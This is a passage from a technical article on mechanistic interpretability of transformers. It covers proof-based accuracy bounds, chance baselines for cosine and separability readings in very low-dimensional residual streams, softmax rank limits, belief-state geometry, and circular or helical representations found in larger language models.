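In a real model, this is only approximately true, so the proof has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out takes the worst possible value for each input. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation". An input counts as correct only if the right answer still has the highest logit. The resulting lower bound on accuracy is valid even if the explanation is poor, but a poor explanation makes the bound low.

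The averages over 151 random seeds show the trade-off:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first. It relies on a theorem that if such a model handles certain simpler sequences correctly, it also correctly handles the sequence they came from. The third proof requires even less checking, but its guarantee is much weaker.

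The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. The head's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which is close to a simple pattern. If the proof simplifies each matrix separately and assumes the errors combine in the worst way, the error bound becomes orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee is worthless.

Yip and colleagues applied the idea to the MLP in models that use the Pizza algorithm. They explain the MLP as numerical integration, in which each hidden unit supplies one thin rectangle under a curve and the sum of the rectangles approximates an integral equal to the required cosine. In their main model, the approximation's actual relative error was between 0.03 and 0.05, but the upper bounds they could guarantee were 0.48 to 0.70. Any bound below 1 is informative, so the explanation passes that test, but it doesn't account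 for most of why the error is so small.

Proofs can also help choose between rival explanations. Two earlier papers had given different explanations of how networks with one hidden layer learned to combine permutations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both had overlooked, and turned the two earlier explanations and their own into proofs. For permutations of five objects, the proof based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks, in a third of the time needed to run every input. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone.

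This is evidence that the newer explanation is more complete, but not that it is the only possible one. A better proof might support an older account, and a low bound for the other 55 percent of networks could mean either that the explanation is wrong for them or that the proof is too crude. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could in principle build such proofs from features extracted from larger models, where errors would accumulate over many more layers.

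## What very few dimensions do to the evidence

Interpretations of tiny transformers usually start from a resemblance between vectors or a pattern in a plot. When each vector has only two numbers, many vectors will resemble each other and many patterns cannot occur, whatever the model has learned. Most of the percentages below come from elementary geometry, not from measurements of trained models.

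### How close a random vector comes

In two dimensions, a cosine of 0.9 with a token vector is weak evidence of a match, because random vectors often reach it. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 25.8 degrees, so the directions that have a cosine of at least 0.9 with a given token vector span an arc of 51.7 degrees, or 14 percent of the circle. If a model has ten token vectors pointing in random directions, a random vector has a cosine of at least 0.9 with one or more of them 79 percent of the time.

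| Dimensions | Chance of a cosine of 0.9 or more with one given token | With at least one of ten tokens | Best cosine that only 5% of random vectors reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 79% | 0.9999 |
| 4 | 1.9% | 17% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.80 |

The last column shows how much the standard for a notable cosine has to change with d. A best cosine of 0.85 would be notable at d = 8 but worthless as evidence at d = 2.

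Trained token vectors are often more regular than random ones, which makes the problem worse in two dimensions. Ten tokens evenly spaced on a circle lie 36 degrees apart, so any vector is within 18 degrees of one of them and has a cosine of at least 0.951 with it. The cosine with the nearest token is 0.98 on average.

The identity of the nearest token can still be informative, since a random vector would pick the predicted token only one time in ten. The probability that the vectors for all ten inputs point to their tokens' successors by chance is one in ten billion only if the vectors are independent, which they may not be. Suppose the head of an untied model rotates the whole circle by 50 degrees and the output table compensates. Fifty degrees is closer to one step than to two, so all ten inputs seem to have gone up by one. A different angle would make them all seem to have gone up by two,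 or by seven. A random rotation gives "add one" one time in ten, so the ten matching tokens count as a single observation. With four tokens on a square, the chance is one in four.

### When a clean separation is surprising

For dividing lines, the effect of dimension is reversed. Suppose a plot shows the even numbers on one side of a line and the odd numbers on the other. There are 2ᴺ ways to sort N points into two labelled groups, and a straight boundary can produce only some of them. *Linear separability* (2015), a blog entry, gives the count, which it credits to a 1965 paper by Thomas Cover. In d dimensions, with the points in general position (in the plane, no three on a line), it is

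```
2 · [ C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d) ]
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The underlying geometry is older, and Cover and Efron trace it to a theorem that Steiner proved for two and three dimensions in 1826.

For twelve tokens in the plane, the count is 2 × (1 + 11 + 55) = 134 out of 4,096.

| Dimensions | Groupings of 12 points that a flat boundary can produce | Share |
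|---|---|---|
| 2 | 134 | 3.3% |
| 4 | 1,124 | 27% |
| 8 | 3,962 | 97% |
| 11 | 4,096 | 100% |

At d = 8, a linear classifier that separates the even token vectors from the odd ones shows almost nothing, because it could separate nearly any other grouping too. At d = 2, the same success is unlikely to happen by chance. If the boundary has to pass through the origin, as it does when the part that reads the vectors has no learned bias, it can separate only 24 of the 4,096 groupings.

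The count also limits which tokens a hidden unit in the MLP can respond to. A ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary and outputs zero on the other. In a two-dimensional model without normalisation, a unit whose only inputs are the twelve token vectors can pick out only 134 possible sets of tokens, so a unit that is active for exactly the even numbers is a real finding.

The 3.3 percent figure holds only if the researcher chose the grouping in advance. A line can divide twelve points into two non-empty groups in 66 ways, and anyone who looks at the plot first can probably find a name for one of them. The figure also requires that the points can vary independently. Mahajne and Moldwin plot 96 sums of token and position vectors, but the eight points for each token form the same column, shifted by that token's vector. A line that separates the columns therefore gives roughly as much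 evidence as one that separates twelve points, not 96.

A separation can also be a by-product of a different structure. If the numbers 0 to 10 lie on a circle of frequency 5, adding one moves almost halfway around it. The six even numbers then lie on one side of the circle and the five odd numbers on the other. A model that only adds one modulo 11 does not need to distinguish even from odd, but its token plot would separate them perfectly.

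### What a component can see after normalisation

At d = 2, LayerNorm keeps only a sign, so a model with a final LayerNorm can produce just two final vectors, and therefore just two sets of probabilities. If all inputs are equally common, it can get at most half the answers right when adding one modulo 4, and at most a fifth when adding one modulo 10.

The result can fall between the two end points because software adds a tiny constant, typically 0.00001, to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The shortfall is noticeable when the two entries differ by less than about 0.013. Training could in principle use these in-between positions, but the model would still have to encode everything in one number. High accuracy on many tokens in such a model is a reason to check the configuration before interpreting any vectors.

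LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's components, which removes one dimension. At d = 4, this leaves points on a sphere in three-dimensional space, so chance matches become more common. If the mean is subtracted from the token embeddings too, a random vector has a cosine of at least 0.9 with at least one of ten random tokens 40 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent without LayerNorm. At d = 8, the chance rises from 0.5 to 1.2 percent. The reverse-and-add-one model in *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability* has d = 4, LayerNorm and five tokens, which gives a chance of 23 percent.

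At d = 2, RMSNorm keeps only a vector's angle, which is enough to distinguish tokens on a circle but not tokens in every arrangement. In the grid that solved addition modulo 17, the point (1, 1) stood for the answer 5 and (2, 2) for the answer 10. Both lie in the same direction from the origin, so an MLP that reads the stream through RMSNorm receives the same input for each. Training would have to move the grid away from the origin, for instance with a position vector, until every point lay in a different direction. A grid in a network without normalisation, such as Muşat's, therefore doesn't show what a network with RMSNorm would learn.

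RMSNorm removes the residual vector's length from a component's input, but the length remains in the residual stream, where the same addition changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. This sensitivity can also cause the sudden loss spikes described earlier.

### Probabilities that two dimensions cannot produce

The unembedding turns d numbers into one logit per token, which limits the possible predictions however capable the rest of the model is. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) gives the general result. The true log-probabilities form a table A with one row per context and one column per token. The model's table of logits is the product of its final vectors and its output vectors, which have d entries each, so the table's rank (the number of independent rows) is at most d. Adding a constant to a whole row doesn't change its softmax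 probabilities, and doing so for every row changes the rank by at most one. If d is smaller than rank(A) − 1, the model must therefore get the probabilities wrong in at least one context.

Yang and colleagues studied language models with a few hundred dimensions and tens of thousands of words. They avoided the limit by averaging the outputs of several softmax functions. Averaging the vectors before a single softmax doesn't avoid it, and neither does a larger MLP, because the result is still one vector of d numbers.

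A tiny model can easily reach this limit. Suppose the data for a task modulo 10 contain random errors, so that the right answer should get 91 percent probability and each of the nine wrong answers 1 percent. Matching these probabilities for all ten answers takes nine dimensions, even with learned constants. With only two dimensions, the model has to give some wrong answers more probability than others. A researcher who sees it favour 4 and 6 when the answer is 5 might conclude that it has learned which numbers are close together, even though any two-dimensional model would show some pattern of this kind.

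Most of the tasks described so far have a single right answer. The model can then approach the ideal probabilities by making its vectors longer, but on a circle this soon becomes expensive. If h points exactly at the output vector u of the right answer, and all output vectors have the same length, the lead over the neighbouring token is

lead = ‖h‖ ‖u‖ (1 − cos(2π/p)).

A lead of 5 over both neighbours gives the right answer a probability of about 98.7 percent. The product of the two lengths must then be:

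| Tokens on one circle | 4 | 10 | 17 | 113 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required ‖h‖ ‖u‖ | 5 | 26 | 74 | about 3,200 |

RMSNorm without learned gains fixes the length of h at √2 when d = 2, so for p = 113 the output vectors would need a length of about 2,300, which weight decay works against. Adding a second circle greatly reduces the lengths needed, but the two circles take up four dimensions. For p = 17, circles at frequencies 1 and 4 reach the same lead with a total product of lengths of about 10, instead of 74 with one circle.

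The logit lens can give the right answer a low probability even when the vector points exactly at it. With ten tokens and a product of 1, that answer is only 1.2 times as probable as each neighbour. The probability is low because the vector is short, and a later component may need only to lengthen it.

### Tokens that can never come first

Some output tables have a stronger limitation. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) illustrates it with four tokens in the plane. Three output vectors form a triangle and the fourth lies inside it, so the fourth is a weighted average of the other three. Its dot product with any h is therefore the same weighted average of their dot products, and can't exceed the largest of them. With no learned constants, the fourth token can never have the highest logit.

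In that example the model can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of four tokens. In general, n output vectors in the plane allow at most n(n − 1) rankings, which for ten tokens is 90 out of 3,628,800. Cover showed that every ranking becomes possible once d is at least n − 1.

Grivas and colleagues searched 150 published models and found tokens that could never be the top prediction in 13 of them, all translation models. The affected tokens were rare and mostly noise, so the problem hardly mattered in practice. But those models had at least 256 dimensions. At d = 2, without a learned constant, every token can be the top prediction only if the output vectors are the corners of a convex polygon.

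If a tied model without learned constants also used the grid for addition modulo 17 as its output table, the only corners would be the points for 0, 3, 15 and 16, so the model could never give the other thirteen answers. Muşat's network avoids this because it computes its answer from 32 hidden units. Mahajne and Moldwin's map has zones for the plus sign and the six even numbers but none for the odd numbers, which is harmless because their rule never requires an odd number as an answer.

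A learned constant added to the logit of a token inside the polygon can let that token rank first, but this depends on the length of h. For example, suppose three output vectors of length one are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, a fourth is at its centre, and only the fourth has a constant, 0.3. The fourth token ranks first when h is short, because the other three logits are then below 0.3. If RMSNorm fixes the length of h at √2, one of the other logits is always at least about 0.71, so the fourth token never ranks first. A logit lens that left out the final normalisation would therefore, when h is short, show a token that the model can't rank first.

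### Token, position and result in the same two numbers

The four-token square gives a simple example of crowding. The token vector for 0 is (1, 0). If the position vector added to it is (−0.8, 0.9), the sum is (0.2, 0.9), which is closest to the token vector for 1, with a cosine of 0.98. The vector entering the first layer then already looks like the successor of the token just read, even though no layer has computed that successor.

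Wide models also store more quantities than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which is called superposition. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) credits *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with the first concrete demonstration of superposition in trained networks. Superposition works best for quantities that are rarely present together, since they then seldom interfere with each other. Token and position don't have this advantage because every vector contains both.

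Mahajne and Moldwin's model separates token and position by scale, somewhat as a decimal number can hold one quantity before the point and another after it. Rounding to the nearest token therefore discards the position.

Interference affects weights as well as vectors. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer language model with d = 256, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no normalisation. They multiplied its matrices together to get the direct effect of every token on every logit. For the token "IN", the largest of these effects raises the logit of "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Other components reliably outweigh this effect, so training put little pressure on the weights to remove it.

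The same model shows why reading one component at a time can mislead. In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict the final "E" after "IN". The highest-scoring token is " Mrs" for the direct path from the current token, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP. But all three also score "E" fairly highly, so it has the highest total score.

Turner and colleagues measured how much each connection changes the model's output and whether removing it raises or lowers the loss. Deleting the 70 percent of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and deleting 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1. Choosing which connections to delete by their size worked much worse. About half the connections they sampled still helped on average, so removing the interference left tens of millions of connections to explain.

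Measuring how much every connection helps took too much computation in earlier work. In a model with five tokens, the direct table has only 25 entries, so a researcher can delete each one in turn and run the model on every input. This shows exactly which entries matter, which can't be determined from their sizes alone.

### Vectors that hold beliefs

A residual vector can also hold something that is not a token at all. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generated training data with hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer sees only the tokens and has to work out the probability of each hidden state, which the paper calls the belief state. If the row vector η holds the current probabilities, the update after token x is

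η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**),

where the entries of T⁽ˣ⁾ give the probability of emitting x and moving from one state to another, and **1** is a column of ones that makes the new probabilities add up to one.

One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 0, 1 knows that a random bit comes next. One who sees 1, 0 instead can't tell whether the next token is the 0 that starts the pattern or the 1 that follows it. In both cases, 0 and 1 are equally likely. But if that token is 0, the first observer knows that another 0 follows, and the second knows that a 1 follows. The logit lens would give the same result for two vectors that represent these situations, even if the difference between the vectors matters for later predictions.

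To see whether transformers represent such beliefs, Shai and colleagues trained one with d = 64 on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states. The possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the residual stream to the probabilities of the three states and recovered that pattern.

Results on Mess3 can't show that the model stores more than its next-token prediction, because beliefs and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent for that process. A second process, which emits two random bits followed by their XOR, separates the two. Distances between the model's internal vectors matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but distances between next-token probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. For this process, the pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the vectors from all layers.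 The last layer had lost distinctions that no longer mattered for the next token. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as moving information within the space of beliefs, so intermediate vectors may be partial beliefs rather than steps toward a particular token.

Representing probabilities over n hidden states linearly takes n − 1 dimensions. Mess3 has three hidden states, so these probabilities would fill a two-dimensional stream, leaving no separate direction for anything else. The original blog post, also titled *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, listed as an open question what happens when the stream is too small.

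*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) has since answered part of this question. Its data came from five independent hidden processes running at once. Tracking each process separately takes 10 dimensions, compared with 242 for tracking every combination of states. Transformers with d = 120 and d = 480 both learned to track the processes separately, and 95 percent of the variation in the smaller model's vectors fell within about ten dimensions. When the processes were not quite independent, the models still learned to track them separately first, with some loss of accuracy, and used more dimensions later. Both widths leave ample room for ten dimensions, so the experiment doesn't show which distinctions a model loses when it has too few dimensions even to track each process separately.

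### Controls for a small stream

Shuffling the token labels is the standard check on a nearest-token reading, but four tokens have only 24 orders, so even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in 24. This comparison is also too generous if the vectors lie on a circle. A fairer baseline is to rotate the whole set by random angles and count how often it still reads as "add one". A single model with four tokens can't do better than one in four on this test, so more training runs are needed. If five runs with independent random starts all read as "add one", the probability of this happening by chance is one in 1,024. In an untied model, this requires comparing each run's vectors with the same kind of table.

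A researcher testing whether a line separates two groups of tokens should name the groups before plotting, then count how many other splits of the same sizes a line would also separate. Twelve tokens can be split into two groups of six in 462 ways, and a computer can check them all in moments. This count uses the trained vectors themselves, so it doesn't depend on Cover's assumption about their positions.

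Any calculation of how likely an arrangement of vectors is by chance should use the vectors as the next component receives them. With LayerNorm, this means subtracting each real and random vector's mean before computing cosines. Retraining with RMSNorm, or without normalisation, shows whether the arrangement came from the task or from the constraints of the normalisation.

Grivas and colleagues use linear programming to test exactly whether a token can ever come first, by looking for a vector that ranks it above all others. They found the test slow for vocabularies of more than a thousand tokens, which is not a problem for the small vocabularies here. The search should cover only vectors whose lengths the final normalisation allows. A token that fails the test can't appear at the top of a correctly computed logit lens, so its absence there is not evidence about whether the vector encodes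 it.

Because the stream is crowded, one has to remove its other contents before reading the token. If every token occurs equally often at each position, subtracting the average vector at a position removes that position's contribution. In the example above, this turns (0.2, 0.9) back into (1, 0), the vector for 0. Where the stream may hold beliefs, the candidates have to include beliefs as well as tokens.

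Belief-state studies have developed controls for such fits. Shai and colleagues fitted their map on 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. They also reassigned the beliefs to the wrong inputs, after which the map sent every vector to the centre of the triangle. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, added a control with randomly generated beliefs. One of their models has 4,096 numbers per vector, and they fitted each map on only 1,000 positions. The map could have reproduced almost any set of labels on those positions, so only the score on held-out positions is informative. At d = 2, a linear map to three probabilities has only six free numbers, so a close fit to thousands of inputs is much harder to get by accident.

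A good score can still come from something simpler than the proposed structure. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on text with eight hidden states arranged in a ring. A control model trained on the same eight states, equally often, had an R² only about 0.08 lower. The paper attributes this gap to the first model having learned how one state leads to the next. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the current state, which doesn't require having learned the ring.

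Training the same model at d = 2, 3, 4 and 8 shows which features of a reading depend on having so few dimensions. Raw cosines aren't comparable across these widths. A random vector has a cosine of at least 0.95 with at least one of ten random token embeddings about 66 percent of the time at d = 2, but about once in 2,300 cases at d = 8. Each width therefore needs its own baseline, which should be reported with the model's accuracy, because a model that fails the task at d = 2 may have a different arrangement because it never learned the rule.

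## What carries over to larger models

The residual stream has 1,280 numbers per token in GPT-2 large and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. With this many dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of 0.03 or less with any given token vector, so chance resemblances are much rarer than in two dimensions. But researchers can't plot the whole stream, so they have to choose a few directions to look at.

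### From the current token to the next

At each position, a language model starts with the vector of the current token and ends with a vector that predicts the next one. Two papers differ on where in the network this change happens.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, place much of it in the first layer. They collected residual vectors for 128,000 tokens and fitted two matrices for each layer. One maps the layer's vectors back to the input embeddings, and the other maps them forward to the final residual vectors. The eigenvalues of each matrix give the angles through which it turns, as they do for a modular shift. The median angles for GPT-2 large are:

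| | To the input embeddings | To the final vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 0.0° | 70.5° |
| After the first layer | 56.2° | 46.3° |

The first layer therefore moves the vectors away from the input and towards the output, but they end up only about ten degrees closer to the final vectors than to the input embeddings.

Chang and Bergen also looked for a small set of weights that reproduces bigram predictions, which are predictions of the next token from the current one alone. A tiny model that always adds one to the current token is also following a bigram rule, so these weights are the closest counterpart to its fixed shift. In Pythia 1B they make up 0.17 percent of the weights outside the token tables, and the largest share is in the first MLP. Deleting them damaged the model about as much as deleting a slightly larger set chosen to preserve the model's own predictions,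 while deleting the same number of random weights had almost no effect. This shows that the model depends on these weights, but it doesn't test the interpretation of the angles.

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, find the change much later. They applied the logit lens to Gemma-2-2B, which has tied embeddings, and counted how often the top five decoded tokens included the current token or the actual next token. Over 1,000 sequences, the switch came at around layer 17 of 26. In one passage, layers 0 to 6 mostly decode as the current token and the last six layers as the next token or something similar, while many layers in between decode as unrelated fragments such as "lenker". Cosines with the two tokens' embeddings show a gradual switch in a Llama and a Mistral model too. Lys and colleagues add that no single layer marks the switch and that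 tokens in the same sequence may switch at different depths.

Much of the disagreement arises because the papers measure different things. A fitted matrix can use information about the next token wherever it lies in the stream. If the current token's embedding is still in the stream and the prediction lies in other directions, the logit lens will show the current token.

The targets also differ. Chang and Bergen compare each layer with the model's own final vectors, whereas Lys and colleagues compare it with the next token in the text. If an early guess based on "of" alone is "the" and the text continues with "its", the guess counts as a miss in the second comparison, even though the vector has already moved from the current token to a prediction.

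Even the rotation that adds one depends on the circle's frequency, so the angle also does not measure how much of the computation is complete.

The models may also account for some of the difference, since the logit lens had already given different results for GPT-2 and BLOOM. Applying both measurements to one model would show how much disagreement remains.

Lys and colleagues also trained 12-layer models in which they weakened the old vector before adding a layer's output to it. Models that learned where to do this scored 0.3 to 0.8 points higher on four benchmarks. But they learned to do it at the end of the network, and when the vector was weakened at only one layer, the first layer worked best. Neither location is near the two-thirds depth where Gemma switches, so the gains are weak evidence that the switch causes a problem.

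### Days and months on a circle

Circles of token vectors also appear in language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues trained or reused sparse autoencoders, grouped learned directions that had high cosine similarity to one another, and rebuilt the residual vectors from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the vectors rebuilt from one group formed a circle with the days of the week in order, and those from another group did the same for the months.

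They then asked the models questions such as what day is two days from Monday:

| | Days, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic. A circle can form without any part of the model using it to add, as with the month embeddings derived from Wikipedia.

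Engels and colleagues tested the circle in the other two models by intervening on it. They fitted a map from the five main directions of variation to a circle. They then moved the vector to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day.

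The plane therefore carries the day or month that the model uses. The intervention can't show how the model adds to it, because changing the starting day would change the answer under any method of addition. Llama uses base-10 addition for cyclic concepts, according to the title of a 2026 paper by Feucht and colleagues cited in *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026). If that is right, Llama may read the month from a circle and then add to it without using rotation.

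It is also unclear whether the points between the days represent anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous circle of time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B. But clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much as clock times did.

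Their interventions also count against the continuous reading. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. When they moved the vector steadily round the ring at layer 2, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days.

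Prompts that expressed doubt between two days didn't fill the gaps either. The vectors mostly stayed in the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre, by 21 to 27 percent when the two days were equally likely.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ring consists of seven separate states. They acknowledge that the discrete names of the days cause part of the stepwise pattern, and that continuous concepts such as colour may behave differently. Their result is a reason to be cautious about the half-step rotation test in tiny models too.

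### Addition, successors and line breaks

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) conclude that three mid-sized language models do ordinary addition by storing numbers on helices and applying the Clock algorithm. A helix combines a circle with a straight line, so it can hold both a number's last digit and its overall size. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the models could add linearly but conjecture that Clock is more accurate, because the linear representation is noisy.

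Intervening on the number vectors isn't enough to support this conclusion. Replacing the helix of 3 with that of 5 should raise the answer by 2 under Clock, Pizza or linear addition, so that result would show only that the model uses the helix. A better test would use pairs of numbers whose last digits differ by 5. On a circle with period 10, their vectors are opposite and cancel when added, so Pizza gets no information from that circle, while Clock is unaffected. The test matters because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that small networks trained on modular addition don't naturally learn Clock.

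Interventions partly support the reading of successor heads, because when Gould and colleagues edited a token's last digit, its successor often changed to match. But the last digit repeats every ten steps and the months repeat every twelve, so the last digit can't distinguish January (1) from November (11). Successor heads help predict successions in ordinary training text but also do other jobs, whereas a head in a tiny model may do nothing except shift.

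The clearest counterpart to a shift is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains and predict a line break when the next word won't fit.

The average residual vectors for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, with 95 percent of their variation in six dimensions, so the counts are crowded even in a model this large. A straight-line fit predicted the count from the residual vector with an R² of 0.985, even though the count doesn't lie along one direction. As two counts move apart, the cosine between their vectors falls below zero and then rises above it again, so a positive cosine between distant counts needn't mean that they are related.

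Gurnee and colleagues confirmed with two interventions that the model uses the curve. When they removed the six dimensions, the loss increased greatly only where the next token was a line break. They also took a line of 42 characters, subtracted the average vector for 42 and added the average vector for a different count. Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to control whether the model broke the line.

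Some attention heads then compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. Their query and key matrices slide one curve along the other, so that each count matches a slightly larger width and the head responds when the end of the line is near. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the remaining space. An appendix shows that a linear map can slide a curve along itself if the curve is built from Fourier waves, like the token circles in modular arithmetic.

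Here the shift happens inside the attention score, and no residual vector has to move to the next count. Comparing residual vectors before and after the head would therefore miss the shift.

The team also used its account of counting to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads attend to the previous line break, but in records of code changes they attend to "@@". Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the line-break prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive pairs were mainly code symbols, and many of them also changed the heads' attention.

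### Extracting a small working subspace

These studies began with a quantity that the researchers could name, such as a day or a character count. In *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores*, Joshua Schiffman instead starts from a model's outputs and searches for the subspace that controls them. He collects residual vectors, minus their mean, as the rows of a matrix H. A second matrix, J, holds the derivatives of the chosen outputs with respect to those vectors. The method then computes

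```
H Jᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ
core = span(Hᵀ U_r)
```

where U_r is the first r columns of U. It favours directions in which the vectors vary a lot and on which the outputs depend strongly. Two ablations test the result. Keeping only the core should preserve performance, and removing it should reduce performance to about chance.

A change of basis M turns H into HMᵀ and J into JM⁻¹, which leaves HJᵀ the same, so the method finds the same core in any coordinates. The ablations do depend on the coordinates, because they keep or remove the part of a vector perpendicular to the core, and a stretch changes which directions are perpendicular.

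Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers with d = 128 on addition modulo 53. When the models began to answer new pairs correctly, cores of about 15 dimensions passed both tests. He averaged the core vectors for each answer and fitted a matrix that maps each average to the next answer's average. The matrix's eigenvalues moved onto the unit circle at the same stage of training, as they would if the answers lay on circles. The frequencies differed between runs.

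The fit is meaningful because 15 dimensions and 53 answers give 795 equations for 225 unknowns. But the matrix describes only how the answers are arranged. The model adds two varying numbers, so no part of it needs to apply this matrix. The Clock and Pizza algorithms could both produce the same arrangement.

With continued weight decay, the cores grew to about 50 dimensions and the fitted matrices approached the maximum of 26 frequencies. The growth in dimensions is informative because the measured number of dimensions one must remove to break the model also rose. The number of frequencies is weaker evidence because 26 circles fill 52 dimensions, and in 52 dimensions a matrix can cycle 53 independent averages in any order, with the same eigenvalues each time.

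For GPT-2, the task was to choose a singular or plural verb after phrases such as "The key to the cabinets". The score is the probability that a plural prompt gets a stronger preference for plural verbs than a singular prompt does, so 0.5 is chance. In each model, the core was a single direction:

| Change to the vector | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.911 | 0.934 | 0.921 |
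| Keep only the core | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.975 |
| Remove the core | 0.241 | 0.217 | 0.244 |
| Flip the core | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.021 |

Flipping the core reversed the preference almost completely, and it did the same in models from three other families, with up to 32 billion parameters. This is strong evidence that the core controls the preference, but it doesn't account for everything the models do. Models with only the core scored higher than intact models, so the core doesn't explain the intact models' mistakes. Removing the core lowered the score to well below chance, perhaps because each prompt also contains a noun of the opposite number, and the rest of the vector may reflect that noun's number.

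The cores were also near the output, at layer 11 of 12 in GPT-2 small and at the final vector in GPT-2 large. By that point the model has probably already computed whether the subject is plural, so the direction shows where the model stores the result but not how it computes it. In GPT-2 large, the single dimension follows from the method, because the chosen verb score is linear in the final vector.

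Tasks with more steps need larger cores. When the task was to name the recipient of a gift, a core at the last token could reverse the answer, but removing it left most of the behaviour intact. Performance fell close to chance only when cores at two positions were removed. Together, these cores had 16 to 143 dimensions, depending on the model. Schiffman warns that these tests don't show that every dimension in a core is needed, that the rest of the vector carries no information about the task, or that the altered vectors resemble normal ones.

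### Choosing the plane

When d = 2, the residual stream is itself a plane, so two people who plot the vectors get the same picture, up to a change of basis. In a large model, someone has to choose a plane to project onto, and with enough freedom that choice can produce any picture. For example, the vectors for the seven days of the week are almost certainly linearly independent in thousands of dimensions, so one linear map puts them at the corners of a regular heptagon in calendar order, and another puts them there in alphabetical order.

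Engels and colleagues restricted this freedom by fitting their circle to only five dimensions. But the averages for the seven days span at most six dimensions after their mean is subtracted. If the days differ along all five dimensions, fitting a circle with the days in random order still explains five sixths of the circle's variation on average. Repeating the intervention with shuffled days would show how much its success depends on their calendar order.

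A plane fitted on Mistral's layer 8 worked slightly better there than the plane from the sparse autoencoder. When the same two planes were used on layer 6, the fitted one no longer made the model favour the new answer, while the autoencoder's plane worked about as well as before. The fitted plane may therefore have included directions that were useful only on layer 8.

The order of the days is better evidence when the method for choosing the plane doesn't use that order. Seven points can be arranged around a centre in 360 orders, ignoring the starting point and direction. Engels and colleagues considered up to four planes per group and displayed the clearest, which raises the chance of finding calendar order by accident to at most about one in 90. Twelve months have almost 20 million orders, so an accidental match would be very unlikely even after trying a few planes.

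Gupta and colleagues also checked the order without choosing a plane. They calculated the shortest closed route through the seven averages in the full residual stream. For every ring they fitted, this route visited the days in calendar order.

Comparing subspaces between models requires a similar baseline. Schiffman trained small transformers on a four-state random process and measured the correlations between the best-matching directions in two models' cores. Even random three-dimensional subspaces had a first correlation of 0.89. Only the third correlation clearly separated them from the real cores, at 0.16 for the random subspaces and 0.95 for the cores.
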